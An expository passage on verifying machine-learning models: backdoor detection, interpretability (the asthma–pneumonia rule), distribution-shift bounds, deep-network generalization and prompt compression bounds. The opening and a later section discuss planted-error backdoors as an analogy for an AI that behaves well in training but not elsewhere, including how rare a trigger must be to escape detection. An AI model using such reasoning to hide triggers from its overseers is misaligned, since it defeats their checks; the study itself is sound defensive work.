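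The theorem depends on the trigger z being random. Suppose the honest model f has a single exception, at z, and the attacker moves the exception to another random input. The altered model is wrong about z, but in both the honest and the altered case the defender sees a model with one exception and an input that is not the exception. No defender can then do better than guessing, even though the VC dimension is only 1. The game prevents this by requiring the attacker to choose f before z is drawn at random.

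A much faster defence works for trees if all combinations of answers are equally likely. The defender counts the questions on the path that the input takes and rejects the prediction if there are too many. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the planted error affects at most one combination in 2^40. The honest and altered trees disagree about every input that shares the trigger's answers on its paths through both trees, so those paths must contain at least 40 questions in total. A random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf of the honest tree that is 20 or more questions deep, because each such leaf covers at most one combination in 2^20. The trigger's path through the honest tree is therefore almost certain to have fewer than 20 questions, which leaves more than 20 for its path through the altered tree. This check needs no examples and takes no longer than a prediction.

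Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that when models can be arbitrary logic circuits, no efficient defender can detect planted errors noticeably better than by guessing. They study planted errors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates in training but not elsewhere, though they acknowledge that nothing would force such a system to misbehave on randomly chosen inputs.

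### A rule that was true of the records

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have denied them the care that lowered their death rate.

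Testing on new records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule. The mistake was discovered because someone read the rule. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about it at their next meeting, and the doctors said the pattern was probably real and explained where it came from.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, a network gave the patient who died a higher risk 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a linear model. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. For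 example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model calculates a risk score by adding values from one graph for each feature and ten charts for pairs of features. It ranked 85.8% of pairs of patients correctly, compared with 84.6% for random forests. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, and it had learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Because each graph contributes separately to the score, an expert can delete or redraw one without retraining the model.

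Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is right for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal errors that would pass a test on fresh records, but it doesn't show how often readers find them. The asthma rule contradicted what doctors knew, and they might not have noticed a false rule that matched their expectations. In the apartment experiment described at the start, people who could see a faulty coefficient corrected for it less than people who could not.

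### Bounds for a changed distribution

The lender has no outcomes for the applicants she turned down, but she does have their answers. What can she learn from those answers about the tree's error on all applicants?

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced a way to compare two distributions that takes the class of models into account, called the discrepancy distance. It measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models in the class can change from one distribution to the other. Differences that no model in the class can detect don't count. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states a standard bound that uses a version of this distance for a single model h:

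new error of h ≤ old error of h + λ + disc(h).

Here disc(h) is the largest increase in disagreement between h and any one model in the class from the old inputs to the new ones. The number λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that a single model in the class can achieve.

To prove the bound, let f be the model that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong about a new input, either h disagrees with f or f is wrong too, so the new error of h is at most its disagreement with f on new inputs plus the new error of f. The disagreement on new inputs exceeds the disagreement on old inputs by at most disc(h), and the disagreement on old inputs is at most the old error of h plus the old error of f. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

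*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing the discrepancy distance is hard in general. For the lender's small class, however, the solver that finds her best tree can also calculate disc(h) on her samples. She labels each old borrower with her tree's prediction and each new applicant with the opposite of its prediction, then searches for the 8-leaf tree with the lowest sum of error rates on the two groups. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives disc(h). With 10,000 records from each group, none of them used to build her tree, the result is accurate to within 8.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

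Data about inputs alone cannot determine λ, however much we collect. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and the correct label for them is "low risk" in the records but would be "high risk" if hospitals sent them home. The patients are the same in both cases, so disc(h) is zero. But every model is wrong about the asthmatic patients either in the records or in use, so λ is at least 5%. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) that without labels from the new distribution, no learner can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of λ.

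The lender may have a similar problem. If her loan officers turned people down because of something they noticed in interviews, those people may default more often than borrowers who gave the same 20 answers. She could find out by lending to a few of them, chosen at random, which would give her labels from the new distribution.

The bound can also be loose. Suppose the best 8-leaf tree errs on 7% of both old and new applicants, the lender's tree errs on 8% of the old ones, and disc(h) is 3 points. The bound is then 8 + 14 + 3 = 25%. Stavropoulos removes the first term by training the model differently. On new inputs, his target model disagrees with each model f in the class no more often than f errs on the old records. For the f that achieves λ, the target model's new error is therefore at most the old error of f plus the new error of f, which is λ.

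A learner can check this condition without new labels. If the learner can meet it only on the old inputs, the bound is λ + disc(h), plus a small tolerance. In the lender's example, the bound would be about 17% if the discrepancy for the new model is also 3 points. But the new model may not belong to the class, so the lender may have to give up her readable tree.

### Learners that can refuse

Klivans and colleagues avoid calculating the discrepancy by letting the learner refuse to return a model. The learner receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one. If it returns a model, that model must have low error on the new distribution. If the distribution of inputs has not changed, the learner must, with high probability, return a model. They call this testable learning with distribution shift.

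Suppose the rule "default if the loan is larger than t" is correct for both old and new applicants, for some unknown t. In the records, every loan of up to $9,800 was repaid and every loan of $10,100 or more ended in default. A learner that picks a threshold between these amounts can be wrong only about loans in that gap. Without needing any outcomes, it counts the new applicants who want a loan of that size, and it accepts its threshold if there are few. If the new applicants resemble the old ones, few will fall in the gap, because none of the old loans did.

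The same idea works for halfspaces with many features, where the uncertain inputs lie close to the boundary. If the boundary passes through the centre of the data, the method is fast for the well-behaved input distributions that Klivans and colleagues consider. For other halfspaces, the records may contain almost no examples of one label, which makes the boundary hard to locate. Their algorithm then checks that the rarer label stays rare among the new inputs.

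For decision trees, the method compares averages over the old and new applicants. Suppose each tree asks at most two questions on any path. For any pair of paths, one from each tree, whether the trees disagree about a borrower then depends on at most four of her answers. If answers are coded as 1 and −1, it is enough to compare the averages of all products of up to four answers. For 20 questions, there are 6,195 such averages. If they all match, any two of these trees disagree equally often on old and new applicants, even if the distributions differ in other ways. For larger trees, low-degree polynomials that lie just above and just below the tree's predictions can replace the exact calculation. With n features and uniformly distributed old inputs, the running time for trees of size s is n^O(log(s/ε)).

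Some classes are much harder to learn in this way. For a fixed accuracy, known algorithms learn monotone rules from uniform inputs in time about 2^√n, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. A learner that must also detect harmful changes needs time that grows like 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

A learner that rejects too readily isn't very useful. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the first algorithms could reject after a tiny change in the input distribution, and gives versions that must accept small changes. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues designed tests that accept wide families of harmless changes. They also separated training from testing, so a buyer with little computing power can test a finished model on her own inputs.

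Refusing to predict for individual inputs is often more useful than rejecting the whole model. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that repeatedly looks for simple properties much more common among new inputs than old ones, and sets aside the inputs that have them. If renters with two missed payments make up 10% of new applicants but only 0.1% of past borrowers, the algorithm could refuse to predict for them, which would exclude few past borrowers. For DNF formulas with s terms over n features and uniform old inputs, the running time at a fixed accuracy is n^O(log² s). The exponent in the best earlier result grew roughly like √s.

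All these algorithms allow the new inputs to follow any distribution, but they require the old inputs to follow a known or well-behaved distribution. The lender's past borrowers probably don't meet this requirement, because their answers are correlated. Since her class is so small, she is better off calculating disc(h) directly.

### Questions to put to the model

The lender can also find out, without any records, what her tree would do with borrowers nobody has ever seen. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) work out how hard it is to answer four such questions for trees, perceptrons (halfspaces) and multilayer neural networks with yes/no inputs.

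| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k answers reverse this prediction? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular answers settle the prediction, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some k of this borrower's answers settle the prediction? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some answers fixed, how many combinations of the rest lead to "default"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

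"Fast" means the same here as in the search for the best model. The problems labelled NP-complete and coNP-complete have no fast algorithm unless P = NP, and computer scientists believe that problems with the other two labels are even harder.

To answer the first question for a tree, one counts the answers that the borrower would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite prediction, and takes the smallest count. For a perceptron, one ranks the answers by how far changing each would move the score towards the other side of the threshold, and changes the top k. Counting combinations is also easy for a tree, because a leaf after t questions covers 2^(20−t) combinations of 20 answers. If a hospital's model were a tree, its staff could count the "low risk" combinations with asthma set to yes and with asthma set to no. If the count were higher with asthma, they would have a reason to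 ask a doctor.

Counting is hard for perceptrons only when their weights can be very large. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can add one condition at a time and keep track of how many combinations give each total. For the loan scorecard with seven conditions and 17 points, this shows that 39 of the 128 combinations reach the 11 points that predict default. Limiting a scorecard to small weights therefore makes it easier to check as well as easier to read. For multilayer networks, counting stays #P-complete even with small weights. Under standard assumptions, even approximate counting is hard for these networks, although it is fast for perceptrons with weights of any size.

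A similar cap helps with the one question that is hard for trees. An 8-leaf tree uses at most 7 features, so there are at most 128 sets of answers to try. For the renter with a missed payment described at the start, the search would show that the missed payment alone determines the prediction.

Barceló and colleagues warn that their results concern the worst case and do not define interpretability. Their questions about a model also cover every combination of input values, including impossible ones, such as a borrower who has never had a loan but has missed a loan payment. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the same three kinds of model but considers which inputs the distribution could produce. The answers to such questions describe only the model's behaviour. A count can show that asthma lowers a predicted risk, but a person still has to recognise that as an error.

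All four questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. To compare networks of different depths, Barceló and colleagues use a finer measure of difficulty and limit the number of digits in each weight. If a hierarchy of complexity classes is as strict as researchers believe, finding the smallest change that reverses a prediction is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

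## Applying the same checks to a deep network

Suppose the lender trains a deep network instead of a model she can read. The network passes its inputs through several layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs using adjustable weights and, in the most common design (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training starts from random weights and usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes a few records at a time and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on them. The four questions from the start all apply to this network, but only the first is as easy to answer as it was for a tree.

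### Error on fresh examples

Counting mistakes on fresh records works for a network as it does for a tree. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One network, a small version of the Inception design, has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 per training photograph, and mislabelled 14.25% of the test photographs. If nobody used the test photographs to choose the network, its true error is between 12.9% and 15.6%, at 95% confidence.

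### What a class of networks can fit

The second question was whether any model in the class fits the distribution. For a large enough network the answer is always yes, so the lender learns nothing from asking. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs with d features.

The construction first takes a weighted sum of the features that gives each input a different number, and sorts the inputs by that number from smallest to largest. Hidden unit j has a threshold just below the j-th number, and outputs the amount by which an input exceeds it. The first input activates only the first unit, so the weight on that unit's output can be set to give the right label. The second input activates the first two units, so the weight on the second unit's output can then be set to give the second input its label. Each further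 weight sets the output for one more input without changing the outputs for the earlier ones.

The lender's 20 yes/no answers have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Weighting the answers by 1, 2, 4 and so on gives each combination its own number, so a network with 2,097,172 weights can reproduce any lookup table over them. The simplest tester would reject this class of networks only if borrowers with identical answers had different outcomes, and then it would reject every other class too.

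Deeper networks can fit more labels than they have weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between

c × W L log(W/L) and C × W L log W,

where c and C are constants. The lower bound comes from networks built for the purpose, which store labels in the digits of their weights, much as the rule based on sin(ωx) stores them in the digits of ω. One part of the input selects a weight, another selects a digit, and the layers after the first extract that digit.

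One network of this kind has 8 layers and 1,004,916 weights. A million of those weights store 8 labels each, so the network's VC dimension is at least 8 million. For a sample of up to 4 million records, this makes the margin in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem at least 333 percentage points, which is vacuous because two error rates can't differ by more than 100 points. Even if the VC dimension is exactly 8 million, the margin calculated with the Sauer–Shelah lemma falls below 100 points only at about 350 million records.

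A sharper proof could not restore the guarantee, because for any learner there is a distribution that some network in this class fits perfectly but on which the learner's true error still averages at least 25% after training on 4 million records. This follows from the earlier argument with coin-toss labels.

For a more typical network, with three hidden layers of 512 units and a single output for CIFAR10 photographs, Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound on the VC dimension is about 116 million. The true value could be far lower, and gradient descent might reach only a small part of the functions the network can represent, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues tested directly.

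### Training on random labels

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" replaced the label of every training photograph with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. A network that can find only simple rules should fail to learn these labels, because there is no rule to find. The table gives the results for networks trained on CIFAR10 with no added measures against memorising.

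| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

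With ten categories, guessing gives 10%. The test photographs therefore exposed all four failures, while the training photographs gave almost no sign of them.

The result also held at a larger scale on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A full-sized Inception network trained on random labels matched 95.2% of them, but its accuracy on test photographs was 0.11%.

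Zhang and colleagues then corrupted the CIFAR10 data in other ways. They randomised only some of the labels, shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, shuffled each photograph differently, or replaced the pixels with noise. The networks still fitted the training data. When only some labels were random, test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew, so the networks were memorising the wrong labels while still learning from the right ones.

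Training on random labels took longer, but only by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the factor as 1.5 to 3.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularization, meaning measures that discourage memorising, explained the good results on true labels. They conclude that it is neither necessary for good performance on new data nor enough to ensure it. Of the measures they tested, weight decay pulls weights towards zero, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the photographs. On CIFAR10, random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 59.8% without any of the three measures, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, and 77.84% with all of them. With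 dropout and weight decay switched on, the ImageNet network still matched 91.18% of the random labels.

A network trained on random labels may pick up real structure in its training photographs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training can help or hurt a network when it later learns new photographs. An auditor who finds sensible-looking features inside a network therefore can't conclude that it has learned the right labels.

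### What convergence shows

If the perceptron stops on the lender's 10,000 records, it has found a halfspace that fits them. The earlier counts for halfspaces over her 20 answers imply that the probability of any halfspace fitting coin-toss labels on these records is below 1 in 2^9,782. They also imply, at 95% confidence, that the rule's true error is at most 2.5%. The lender can draw neither conclusion when a large network reaches zero training error, because the network would probably have fit random labels too.

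The difference comes from how many labellings the model class can produce, not from the training algorithm. With 10,000 features in general position, the perceptron would also fit any labels on 10,000 records, so its stopping would be no evidence of accuracy on new records.

In one of the random-label experiments, however, AlexNet trained with weight decay fitted every true CIFAR10 label but failed to converge on random ones. Reaching zero training error under those settings is therefore some evidence that the labels are related to the photographs. But it gives no upper bound on the network's true error, and the comparison requires a second training run on random labels. The lender would learn more by testing the network on a few hundred fresh records.

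Noisy labels are a further obstacle. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, consider a distribution on which even the best possible rule has a true error of q. A network that fits all its training records has a training error of zero and a true error of at least q, so the two differ by at least q however many records there are. Suppose the lender adds enough numeric features that no two borrowers are alike, and even the best rule errs on 7% of borrowers. If a network fits every training record, its training error is at least 7 percentage points below its true error, and no correct bound on the gap can be smaller than that.

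Theorists can say more about convergence when the layers are extremely wide. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit in which the number of units per layer goes to infinity. With the usual scale of starting weights, each weight barely moves during training, but together these small changes alter the output substantially. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, so for squared error and small steps, theorists can calculate where training will end.

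This helps to explain why training succeeds at all, which the perceptron theorem cannot do for networks with several layers. But success is still uninformative because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, even a linear model can fit any labels if it has at least as many independent features as records. The wide-network theory can also predict the average test error, given enough knowledge of the data. In this limit, however, the network's internal features stay fixed during training, whereas in real networks they change. Simon and colleagues note that the theory often overestimates how many examples real networks need.

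### Whether the network is close to the best

The lender could show that no 8-leaf tree has a true error below 6.6% because the best tree on her sample still made mistakes. If some network fits the sample perfectly, the same argument gives a lower limit of zero. The Inception network erred on 14.25% of test photographs, but that result could not show whether it was the best in its class or far from it. It was not the best, because adding random crops to the training data produced a network of the same design with an error of 10.69%.

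A low measured error shows that a network is close to the best in its class. If it errs on 1% of 10,000 fresh records, no other network can beat it by more than 2.4 points. If the measured error is higher, the buyer needs information about the whole class, and an untrusted trainer can give only limited help. For the network with a VC dimension of at least 8 million, Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound means the buyer needs at least 111,000 examples to verify that a model is within one percentage point of the best. Measuring the model's own error to within one point takes about 18,400 examples.

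However, the class of all networks may be too broad. Stochastic gradient descent on real photographs might produce only a small set of well-behaved networks, for which uniform convergence might hold. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable on every distribution, but that this doesn't settle whether uniform convergence can explain one algorithm's results on one distribution. After the random-label experiments, many theorists looked for bounds that depend on properties of the trained weights, such as their distance from their starting values.

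Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that these bounds can get worse as the data increase. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each image and stopping once the network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. With ten times as many training images, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds they examined grew almost five times larger. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches of images. They then asked whether the problem was with these particular bounds or with uniform convergence itself.

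### Why the models that training produces are still too many

Their main example is a linear model. Suppose each of 10,000 records has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features. A few signal features together form the vector 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/100. The other 10 million features are Gaussian noise, scaled so that the squared length of each record's noise is about 32.

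1. Training starts with all weights at zero and adds y times the features of each record once. The signal weights become 20,000u, and the noise weights become the sum of every record's noise multiplied by its label.
2. For any record, the signal contributes 20,000u · 2yu = 4y to the score, which has the right sign.
3. The noise in a fresh record has nothing to do with the noise weights, so it typically changes the score by only about 1. The model errs on about 4 in 100,000 fresh records.
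4. The noise in a training record is part of the noise weights, so it adds about 32y. The score is about 36y, and the model makes no training mistakes.
5. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training record, but keep the signal and the label. The score becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the model is wrong about all 10,000 altered records.

Uniform convergence fails here because Gaussian noise is symmetric, which makes the altered sample exactly as likely as the original. A bound that holds with 75% confidence may ignore up to a quarter of all possible samples, but it must hold for all the models at once on every other sample. At least half of all samples remain along with their altered versions. For nearly all of these, the model trained on the original has a true error close to zero but a sample error of 100% on the altered version. A single such pair raises the bound to almost 100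 percentage points.

Now suppose we keep only the models that this training procedure produces from the remaining samples. This is the smallest class to which the method can be applied, and every model in it can be nearly perfect on fresh data. But the bound is still vacuous, because the argument used only models of this kind. Each model has its own bad sample, but the bound can exclude only one set of samples for all the models.

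Setting the noise weights to zero would give an accurate model with few weights and a good bound, but it would be a different model. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that deep networks similarly combine a simple pattern, which accounts for most predictions, with many tiny irregularities that depend on the training sample.

A network with 100,000 hidden units was trained to tell apart two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the number of training points rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. When each training point was moved straight across to the other sphere and given that sphere's label, the network misclassified all the moved points at every sample size, because its boundary bulged around each training point. Here too, the altered sample was as likely to be drawn as the original.

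Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the sample error and the true error can differ in either direction. A buyer cares only about how far the true error can exceed the sample error, and their argument would not apply to a bound that limits only that. However, they know of no easy way to obtain one. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to models with randomly drawn weights and are usually one-sided, fail in their examples. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization.

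### A defence of uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the method fails when applied directly to such models. They propose applying it to a surrogate, a related model that fits the training data less closely. The gap between the true error and the sample error of the original model h is then the sum of three parts:

- the true error of h minus that of the surrogate;
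- the surrogate's own gap between true and sample error;
- the surrogate's sample error minus that of h.

Uniform convergence only has to limit the second part.

One of their examples is a model built from records of yes/no answers. It is wrong only about people outside the training data whose answers are the exact reverse of those in some training record. With 10,000 records, 40 questions and all combinations of answers equally likely, its true error is below 1 in 100 million. But if every answer in the training sample is reversed, the model is almost certainly wrong about every record in the resulting sample, so a uniform bound for such models must exceed 99.99 percentage points.

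For each prediction, the surrogate randomly redraws the first 25 answers in every training record and rebuilds the model. Its true error equals the original's on average. But it depends only on the other 15 answers in each record, so there are far fewer possible surrogates, and uniform convergence holds for them. This gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the original model's average true error. Redrawing only 20 answers gives a bound of 7%.

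Negrea and colleagues' other example is linear regression with more features than records, where the surrogate is the model that training would have produced if the labels contained no noise. They corrected the theorem after a reader found that the proof was missing an assumption. It now requires the same conditions as an earlier analysis of the problem and gives essentially the same bound.

The defence shows that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation, but it doesn't give the lender a check. She would need labels without noise to build the surrogate for linear regression, and the model in the first example relies on the true rule. If she had either, she wouldn't need to check the network.

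### Errors on rare inputs

The two-sphere experiment also bears on the fourth question, about inputs that the distribution rarely produces. The network's errors lay close to its training points, in regions so small that fresh examples almost never landed there. Nagarajan and Kolter found these errors because they knew the true rule and had the training data, but a buyer usually has neither.

The methods that worked for trees help little with deep networks. A large network can treat a single combination of answers as an exception, which an 8-leaf tree cannot do. All four of the questions that Barceló and colleagues ask about models are computationally hard for multilayer networks.

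Christiano and colleagues' defence against planted errors also depends on the VC dimension. If the network's VC dimension is 8 million, their bound on the chance of failure stays within 5% only if the error affects at most one input in 2.4 billion. For an error that rare, the defender would have to label about 480 million inputs with the suspect network each time it trained a replacement. For trees, the same bound covered errors that affected one borrower in 14,000.

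### The 2026 dispute over deep learning theory

In 2026 a series of LessWrong posts argued that the random-label experiments and Nagarajan and Kolter's paper had together ended the classical attempt to explain deep learning. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes its title as an exaggeration. Its central argument is that the same networks, trained the same way, gave accurate models from true labels and useless ones from random labels. A complexity measure that depends only on the class of networks and the training method has the same value in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

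That argument is sound, but the post goes too far in suggesting that VC theory implies a network with 100,000 weights should be useless on new data. VC theory gives the conditions under which a guarantee is available for every distribution. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a class without such a guarantee can still do well on the distributions people meet in practice.

A commenter replied that newer theories of wide networks already reproduce some of the success on handwritten digits. The commenter compared the field to physics before the Second World War, which had useful partial theories but no complete one. The post's author answered that theory deserves more investment, but that theorists had lowered their ambitions too far in the newer work.

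The author partly withdrew this criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, crediting research on a different infinite-width limit, in which networks do change their internal features. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs extended this work to deep networks and led to a method for tuning training settings on a small network and reusing them on a large one. The author still considers both papers damning for uniform convergence and thinks the newer work answers different questions. The tuning method can save a great deal of computing, but it puts no limit on the error of the finished network.

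Simon and colleagues make the strongest case for optimism. They argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging from exactly solvable models, infinite limits, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and patterns that recur across different networks. They compare it to physics and describe a theory in which accurate predictions of average behaviour matter more than rigorous worst-case bounds. Such a theory could explain why networks usually do well on new data. For a lender with one network, though, counting that network's mistakes on fresh records is more useful than predicting the average error of similar networks.

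Average predictions could help more with the third question. A theory might predict that a network of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, should err on 5% of borrowers. If a company delivered one that erred on 9%, the lender would have reason to suspect poor training. This comparison resembles Mutreja and Shafer's weaker goal of checking a model against its training program. It would not prove that 5% is the lowest possible error rate, and it would depend on assumptions about the data. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that no current theory can reliably predict in advance how fast error falls as networks and datasets grow across realistic settings.

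Learning mechanics is poorly suited to the fourth question because it mainly describes coarse averages. Simon and colleagues expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and a planted error is handcrafted.

A theorem about individual networks would do more to restore a check on training data. Many researchers believe that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data. If a measurable kind of simplicity limited a network's true error, the lender could measure it and obtain a guarantee. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether training has this tendency in general. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to its performance on new data. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes an unproved assumption look like a familiar principle.

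The size of a model's weights can be a misleading guide to its test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to handwritten digits, choosing the smallest weights that reproduced every training label. Processing the images with a standard filter before fitting increased the length of the weight vector from about 220 to 390 but reduced the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

A model's description length is easier to justify as a measure of complexity, because few models have short descriptions in a language fixed in advance. Compression bounds extend this idea to networks.

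## Checking a network through a shorter description of it

The union bound gives every model in a class the same margin, so if the class is enormous, the margin is useless even for a model that someone could describe in a few words. A weighted version of the bound gives each model its own margin, which depends on the length of the model's description in a language fixed before anyone sees the training data. A network can then have a useful guarantee from its training data if it, or a model that can replace it, has a short description.

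### A separate margin for each model

Before drawing the sample, give each model h a weight w(h), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. For any one model, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(true error of h ≥ sample error of h + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Instead of an equal share of the accepted failure probability δ, each model gets the share w(h)δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the model's margin. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

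true error of h ≤ sample error of h + √((ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The weights can come from a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If h has a codeword of L(h) bits, setting w(h) = 2^(−L(h)) gives weights that add up to at most 1, and each bit adds ln 2, about 0.69, to ln(1/w(h)). Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives this proof and points out that the weights don't have to reflect how the model was trained. Badly chosen weights loosen the bound but don't invalidate it.

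Weights also help the lender who wanted to raise her cap from 8 leaves to 12 after seeing a poor fit. She can give all trees with k leaves a total weight of 2^(−k) and divide it equally among them. An 8-leaf tree then takes 55 bits to describe and a 12-leaf tree takes 87. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the margins are 4.5 and 5.6 percentage points. They hold even if she looks at the records before choosing the number of leaves.

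### Prompts as hypotheses

A language model is a network that estimates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the lender puts a 20-token instruction, or prompt, in front of each borrower's record and has a fixed language model answer "default" or "repays". If there are 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000^20 possible prompts, and it takes 312 bits to specify one. With equal weights, the margin on 10,000 records is

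√((20 ln 50,000 + ln 20) / 20,000) = 0.105,

or about 10 percentage points. It holds for whichever prompt she picks, even if she tries thousands of them on the same records.

The network may have billions of weights, but they don't appear in the formula because they were fixed beforehand. This is true only if the language model was not trained on the lender's records. Otherwise, it could have memorised the outcomes, and a short prompt might be enough to retrieve them. The margin is also wide for so many records, since 137 fresh ones would give the same upper limit.

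*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP can classify a photograph by scoring it against a text written for each category and choosing the category with the highest score. The paper imitated excessive prompt tuning with a search program that, at each position in a text, tried all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary and kept the one that gave the fewest training errors.

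| Photographs | Prompts | Training error | Test error | Bound with equal weights | Bound with language-model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | found by search | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | found by search | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet | written by people | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

In the last column, a prompt's weight is the probability that a second language model, LLaMA-7B, assigns to its text, so ordinary phrases have shorter descriptions than random strings of tokens. If each token in the lender's prompt had a probability of about 1 in 50 given the tokens before it, her margin would fall from 10.5 to 6.4 points.

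Prompts also behaved differently from trained networks when the labels were random. As Akinwande and colleagues randomised more of the CIFAR10 labels, training and test accuracy fell together, because no short prompt could reproduce the noise.

A model with a better guarantee can still have a higher test error. With 20 photographs per category of CIFAR10, the prompts had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%. A linear rule trained on CLIP's internal features had a test error of 3.8%, but its bound was vacuous.

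In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) obtained non-vacuous bounds with at most 160 examples by choosing better weights. Their task was to detect hate speech, and they set the weights with a language model that had first read a sentence describing the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a bound on its error of 46.8% at 90% confidence, and a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt, chosen only for accuracy, made fewer training errors but more test errors, and its bound was vacuous. A bound of 46.8% is barely better than tossing a coin, so these bounds are more useful for choosing between prompts than for approving one.

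Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't confirm that CLIP had not seen the photographs, because its training data are not public. Their bounds also don't explain why CLIP's features are good enough for a short prompt to work.

### Compressing the weights

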